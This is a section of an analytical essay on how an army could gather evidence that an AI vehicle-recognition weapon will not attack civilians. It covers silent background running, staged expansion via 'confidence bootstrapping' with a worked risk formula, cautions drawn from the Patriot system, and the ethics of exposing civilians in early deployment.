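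Confidence that an update has not made the system worse needs its own evidence. Salako, Strigini and Zhao say that adding an independent safety check can justify very high confidence. If a recogniser can fire only when a second program agrees, it can attack only civilians it would also have attacked without the check. Fixing known faults is weaker evidence, because a fix can introduce new ones. Confidence in a fix should depend on how often similar fixes have made things worse. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of updates do harm, a developer would need 299 harmless updates, or about 25 years of monthly releases.

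The Patriot missile system gives reason for caution. After the 2003 war, the Army developed a software update to address many of the faults that had emerged. Hawley reports that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that led to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the update's operational test. Both the software and poor training contributed.

An army can also save sensor data from the field and run the new version on it. It then needs to check every vehicle that the new version nominates as a target and the old one didn't. This finds new errors efficiently, as long as the developer didn't train the new version on the same data and someone can still establish what each vehicle was.

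### Running the recogniser silently

An army can build a record at less risk by running the recogniser in the background and logging what it would have attacked, while people make the real decisions without seeing its output. Ten drones that each examine 500 vehicles a day would log 30,000 sightings in six days, though the effective number of trials would be smaller because repeat sightings of the same commuters are not independent.

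Silent running also makes it easier to check whether the recogniser was right. If it identifies a van as a target and nobody attacks, observers can follow the van and may see it delivering vegetables to a market. Salako and Muhammad explain that software is harder to assess once it acts. If an automated car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may still have been unnecessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

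Similarly, if soldiers attack a civilian vehicle that the recogniser had also nominated as a target, the army may record it as an enemy vehicle, in which case the log will not show the recogniser's error.

Silent running can't show how soldiers will behave once they see the software's output. The Patriot crews, for example, had learned to trust their software. It also can't show how the enemy will adapt, since the enemy has little reason to change its vehicles or tactics in response to a recogniser that never fires.

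### Widening the limits in stages

After silent running, an army can arm a few weapons and expand their use as evidence accumulates. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, call this "confidence bootstrapping". Limited confidence is enough to justify limited use, and if that use is safe, the army can justify expanding it. They calculate how much longer a system can operate before the chance of any mishap reaches an accepted level, rather than trying to prove a tiny error rate at the outset. This period, which they call the confidence horizon, gets longer as mishap-free operation continues.

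A simple example shows how this works. Suppose the commander is 90% confident that a weapon's error rate is so low that she can ignore it over the planned stages, and she assumes nothing about the other 10%. In the least favourable prior, that 10% sits at a single higher rate *q*. If the weapon has examined *n* civilian vehicles without an error, the chance of an error in the next *n* is

0.1[(1 − *q*)ⁿ − (1 − *q*)²ⁿ] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − *q*)ⁿ].

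This is at most about 2.6% for any *q*, because a very bad weapon would probably have erred already and a good one will probably not err soon. She can therefore make each stage as long as all previous use while keeping its risk below 2.7%. If she accepts a 5% risk, each stage can be about three times as long as all previous use.

The formula gives no such protection at the start, when there is no record and the chance of an error in the first stage could be the full 10%. Strigini (2025) makes a similar point in workshop slides. An assessor who is 90% sure that the risk of a mishap is one in ten million per mission, but thinks it might otherwise be one in a hundred, should expect a risk of about one in a thousand. Silent running could supply the first error-free cases without anyone being attacked because of the recogniser's output.

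Bishop and colleagues warn that a growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. A hundred drones could use up a horizon of 30,000 vehicles in less than a day, which may be too little time to find an error before the next expansion.

The same calculation can't justify moving the system to a new kind of place. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) suggests relaxing operating restrictions as confidence grows, but a clean record over open desert is weak evidence about a town. Zhao and colleagues also apply their two-rate model to this problem, replacing the second software version with a second city. To use it, the commander would have to justify her confidence that the town is no harder for the system than the desert, and it probably is harder.

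The limits also have to tighten after an error. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, criticises the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Without such a rule, an army can keep expanding its use of the system while it investigates, and the calculated risk no longer applies.

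### The risk to civilians in early stages

Even a cautious first stage puts civilians at risk to gather evidence, without asking for their consent. Supporters can reply that every alternative, including targeting by soldiers, also puts civilians at risk, perhaps at greater risk.

This reply works if the weapon replaces attacks that soldiers would otherwise have made, and if there is good reason to expect it to make fewer mistakes than they would, even in its first stage. If it makes additional attacks possible, its errors add to theirs. The comparison also requires a human misidentification rate, which nobody has measured. Silent running exposes civilians to no additional attacks, so an army has little excuse for arming the recogniser before learning what it can from silent running.

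Where an army first uses the weapon also matters. Shabibi reports that Maven's integration lead, Colin Carroll, told the journalist Katrina Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than higher-profile conflicts. Bot Mutiny quotes Manson as writing that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high" there. The risks may have been lower for the US military, but not for Somali civilians. An army that starts where its mistakes attract little attention will probably also discover fewer of them, so its record will be weak evidence for using the weapon anywhere else.
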